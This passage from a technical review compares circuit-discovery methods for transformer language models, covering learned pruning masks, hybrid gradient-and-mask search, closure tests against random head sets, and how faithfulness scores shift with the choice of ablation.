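Here a and b set the weight of each term. The faithfulness loss is low when the circuit alone gives the model's answers. The completeness loss is low when everything outside the circuit, running alone, spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. If two components can substitute for each other and the circuit includes only one, the other can still do the task, and the completeness loss rises.

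Their method, DiscoGP, can train masks on edges alone or on edges and individual weights together. On IOI, the joint version found a circuit with 2% of the edges and 1.8% of the weights that always ranked the right name above the wrong one. Without that circuit, the rest of the model was right 49.2% of the time, about the 50% expected from guessing. But removing ACDC's circuit also lowered accuracy to 50.6%, so this result doesn't show that the completeness loss captured more substitutes. Yu and colleagues set removed parts to zero, which can disable a model even if they include only half of a redundant mechanism.

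Training a mask over millions of weights may also assemble a new solution from parts of the model instead of isolating the one the model uses. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) measured how closely each circuit reproduced GPT-2's predictions over the whole vocabulary. On IOI, DiscoGP's divergence was 6.69 and Edge Pruning's was 0.17, although their accuracies were similar, at 93% and 95%. A circuit can therefore choose correctly between Mary and John while its other predictions differ greatly from the model's.

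### Pruning heads, layers and neurons together

Haider and colleagues apply masks to components instead of edges. In a single training run, they learn separate masks for whole attention and MLP layers, individual heads, and individual neurons. Each component's output is a mixture:

output = m × clean activation + (1 − m) × corrupted activation

If the mask for a whole layer closes, so do the masks for everything in it.

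On the year task in GPT-2 small, pruning left 9 heads and half of the MLP layers, with a divergence of 0.048 and an accuracy of 99%. Andersen and colleagues' path-patching circuit for the same task has 8 heads and keeps every MLP layer. Pruning can thus return a circuit with very few heads, although the two studies measured performance differently. On the other two tasks, pruning left more heads than path patching did, with 34 versus 21 for IOI and 32 versus 5 for pronouns.

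The IOI circuit surprisingly contains no attention in layers 1, 6, 8 or 11. It therefore lacks S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10, even though noising head 8.6 did more damage than noising any other head when the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names. The choice of corrupted sentence may explain their absence. If that sentence repeats a name in the same position as the original, the mask can remove layer 8's attention without losing the position signal, which makes these heads appear unnecessary even though the model uses them.

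Training the component masks took 350 seconds and 6 GB of memory, compared with 46 minutes and 33 GB for Edge Pruning. Runs with five seeds on Llama-3.2-1B selected consistent heads, but the method could still be dropping the same substitute every time. The masks also don't show which components send information to which, so a researcher would still need path patching or a search over edges.

### Combining gradient scores with learned masks

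A fast gradient score can shorten the search for an edge mask. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) first use edge attribution patching with a very low threshold to remove only edges with almost no estimated effect. They then run Edge Pruning on the remaining edges, using the gradient scores to set the masks' starting values.

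| Method, with about 94% of edges removed | Logit difference | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient scores alone | 3.13 | 4 seconds |
| Edge Pruning alone | 3.48 | 2,921 seconds |
| Hybrid | 3.42 | 1,579 seconds |

At this circuit size, gradient scores alone missed some of the S-inhibition heads, while the hybrid kept all four. Gu and colleagues say this is because the heads work cooperatively and so have low individual importance. However, when Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised each head separately, all four ranked among the six most important in the model. The heads' low edge scores therefore more likely come from errors in the gradient estimate, or from dividing each head's effect among many edges.

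The hybrid can also lose redundant components, because even a low threshold removes substitutes whose gradient is zero, and it does so before mask training begins. Gu and colleagues tested only the IOI task in GPT-2 small, so their results don't show how often this happens.

### Testing a proposed circuit against random heads

Removing a large set of heads usually damages a model, so the damage from removing a proposed circuit means little without a comparison. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) calls this comparison a closure test, which has four steps.

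1. Run the intact model on 2,000 examples and record its average loss, its accuracy and the logit of the right token.
2. Set the outputs of the proposed heads to zero and measure the change in all three.
3. Repeat step 2 with five random sets of the same size, drawn from the other heads.
4. For each measure, calculate

   z = (change for the proposed set − average change for the random sets) / standard deviation for the random sets

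The proposed set passes if removing it raises the loss, lowers accuracy and lowers the correct token's logit. At least one z-score must also be above 1.8 in absolute value, and at most one of the five random sets may raise the loss as much when removed.

Xu applied the test to groups of heads that tend to attend to the same inputs. Shared activity doesn't show that heads perform a task together, since they may only be responding to the same input.

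| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Average change for random sets | z for loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, artificial repetitions | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | +1.8 |
| Pythia 1B, artificial repetitions | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | +2.1 |
| OLMo 1B, ordinary text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | +36.4 |
| Pythia 1B, ordinary text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | +2.0 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B, ordinary text | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −5.6 |

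The first four groups passed. The fifth comes from a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP units. Removing that group *improved* predictions, even though a statistical check had confirmed that the heads' joint activity was not due to chance. (The figures in the table are for the type of input on which Xu had found the group.)

Five random sets are too few for a strong conclusion. If the proposed set were random, it would do more damage than all five one time in six. With 99 random sets, the chance would be one in 100. The z-score of 36.4 is also high largely because the random sets had very similar effects, with a standard deviation of only 0.043. The proposed group in that comparison did less damage than the 5 heads in the first row, which scored 1.8.

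The random sets should also come from the same layers as the proposed set, because removing early heads may do more damage than removing late ones. Xu matched the layers in the two tests on artificial text, but the general procedure draws heads from the whole model. All ten heads in the third row are in the first two layers.

For Pythia on ordinary text, removing the group lowered the right token's logit by 3.00 (z-score −52.5) but hardly changed the loss. Xu attributes this to later layers repairing most of the damage and recommends treating the logit as the main measure. But a logit affects the prediction only relative to the other logits. The loss is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits, minus the right token's logit. If the loss rose by 0.05 while that logit fell by 3.00, the first term must have fallen by 2.95. Most of the drop was therefore shared by competing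 tokens, and a shared drop leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The fall in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that the group matters.

Closure tests can also check whether a head plays the role that researchers inferred from where it attends. Early in Pythia 1B's training, the heads that would become previous-token heads already attended strongly to the previous token, but removing them did no harm. Early in OLMo 1B's training, heads that would later attend to the start of the text hardly did so yet, but removing them lowered accuracy.

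A circuit can pass a closure test without being complete or minimal. Adding idle heads to a real circuit would hardly change the damage caused by removing it, and removing one of two circuits that can substitute for each other might do no damage. Wang and colleagues' tests of completeness and minimality address those cases.

### A faithfulness score depends on the ablation

A basic check is to run the circuit with everything else ablated, but this can give very different results. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had reported as recovering 87% of the model's logit difference. Its score ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on the method.

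| Change in method | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Higher |
| Use values from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though the difference was not significant for edges |
| Ablate at every token position instead of specific ones | Lower |
| Calculate the average activations from more sentences | Higher |
| Average the percentages for separate sentences | Higher |

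Ablating edges at specific token positions comes closest to testing the circuit Wang and colleagues described, but it gave a median well above 100%.

The last row of the table concerns only the arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. When the model's own logit difference is close to zero, the percentage for that sentence can be huge, and Miller and colleagues found some in the tens of thousands. Scores also varied widely among ordinary sentences, so the average can be good even when the circuit fails on many of them.

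The choice of ablation can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues examined a small transformer compiled to calculate what proportion of the preceding characters are "x". One edge carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input of a given length. Resampling the edge, which replaces its value with one from another input, changes nothing, but setting it to zero removes information the model needs, so the edge belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues had searched for this circuit with resampling but compared the results with a reference based on zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both, all three search methods they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

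This helps explain why ACDC's IOI circuit chose the right name only 51.6% of the time when Yu and colleagues set everything else to zero. They used this result against patching, which they argue is too lenient because activations from matched sentences are almost identical to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 on the IOI task. But that similarity is deliberate, and ACDC searched only for the components that distinguish the two names, while the rest of the model handled the grammar and predicted that a name would come next. Zero ablation removes that support and tests whether the circuit can do the whole task alone.

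Rankings on benchmarks such as MIB hold only for the ablation that the benchmark uses. A fair comparison of pruning and patching requires searching for both circuits with the same replacement values, then testing them at equal sizes on the same new prompts. Repeating the test with a second kind of ablation shows whether the better circuit still scores higher when the task changes from choosing between two names to producing a name at all.
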